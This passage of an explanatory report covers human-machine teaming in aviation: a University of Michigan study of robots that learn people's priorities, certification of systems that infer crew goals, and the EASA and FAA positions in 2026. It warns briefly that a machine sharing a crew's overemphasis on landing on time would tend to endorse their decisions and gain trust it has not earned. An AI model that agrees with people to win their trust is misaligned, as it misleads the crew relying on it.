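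In computer simulations, a person's trust in a robot fell sharply if the two valued safety and speed differently and a threat was likely. The mismatch mattered much less when a threat was unlikely. Even with shared priorities, trust was generally low if both were extremely cautious, because the robot's caution often turned out to be unnecessary.

The researchers then tested three versions of the robot with 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed one mission with each version. Each mission had 40 sites, 23 of which contained threats.

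| Average result | Did not learn the person's priorities | Learned them but kept its own | Learned and adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices matching the robot's advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. Learning the person's priorities made little difference to trust unless the robot also adopted them. Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance changed little because the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The students faced only the high-risk version of the task, so the finding about low risk comes only from the simulations.

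It could be harmful for a crew to trust a machine because it agrees with them. If a crew gives too much weight to landing on time, a machine with the same priorities would tend to support the crew's decisions, and the crew might trust it more as a result.

### Certifying a model of the crew

To get a new aircraft approved, a manufacturer has to analyse its possible failures, including how the crew is likely to respond. Experience with similar equipment often helps, but there is much less of it for a machine that models the crew's goals. Such a machine can misjudge those goals even when all its hardware is working. The crew's response would also depend on what they thought the machine had inferred.

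Neogi and colleagues report that the industry has no well-established guide for checking such assumptions about crews. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to address the gap, and a subcommittee began drafting reports.

Mathematical proof can help with part of the problem. The Collins team proved that its example system still met its requirements after the team added the function that learned pilots' preferences. But researchers at Iowa State University, working in the same NASA programme, pointed out that such an analysis cannot assure safety if the designers left a dangerous scenario out of their model. Unexpected behaviour by the crew could be one such scenario.

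The most practical answer is to give the inference little authority. A manufacturer can test a fixed comparison between two altitudes much more thoroughly than a program that adapts to each pilot, and a wrong message does less harm than a wrong movement of the controls. For more ambitious systems, Neogi and colleagues suggest starting with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the benefits could justify some unknown risk. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) lists research still needed before deployment, including ways to show that the AI components are correct and harmless.

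### The regulators' positions in 2026

European regulators have begun to write rules for AI that works with people. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without any link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person, including with decisions |
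| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with people, and makes decisions or acts automatically under their oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A program that only warned about a goal conflict would probably be at Level 1, and one that acted on an inferred goal under the crew's supervision at Level 2. According to the online summary *easa ai concept paper*, EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation, where the AI helps a person reach their own goal, and collaboration, where the two pursue a shared goal.

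EASA accepts human-AI teaming in principle but warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants people to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, clear responsibility and ways to override the system and recover. It also wants more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the AI, which would favour systems that warn over systems that act.

Much of this is still at the proposal stage. EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and accepted comments until 12 August.

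The United States has taken a more conventional approach. Its rules for airliners have no separate category for a machine teammate. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with people. A cockpit system that inferred the crew's goals would have to meet the existing rule on flight crew error. That rule requires predictable behaviour, which could be hard to demonstrate if the system responded differently to the same pilot action depending on what it had inferred.
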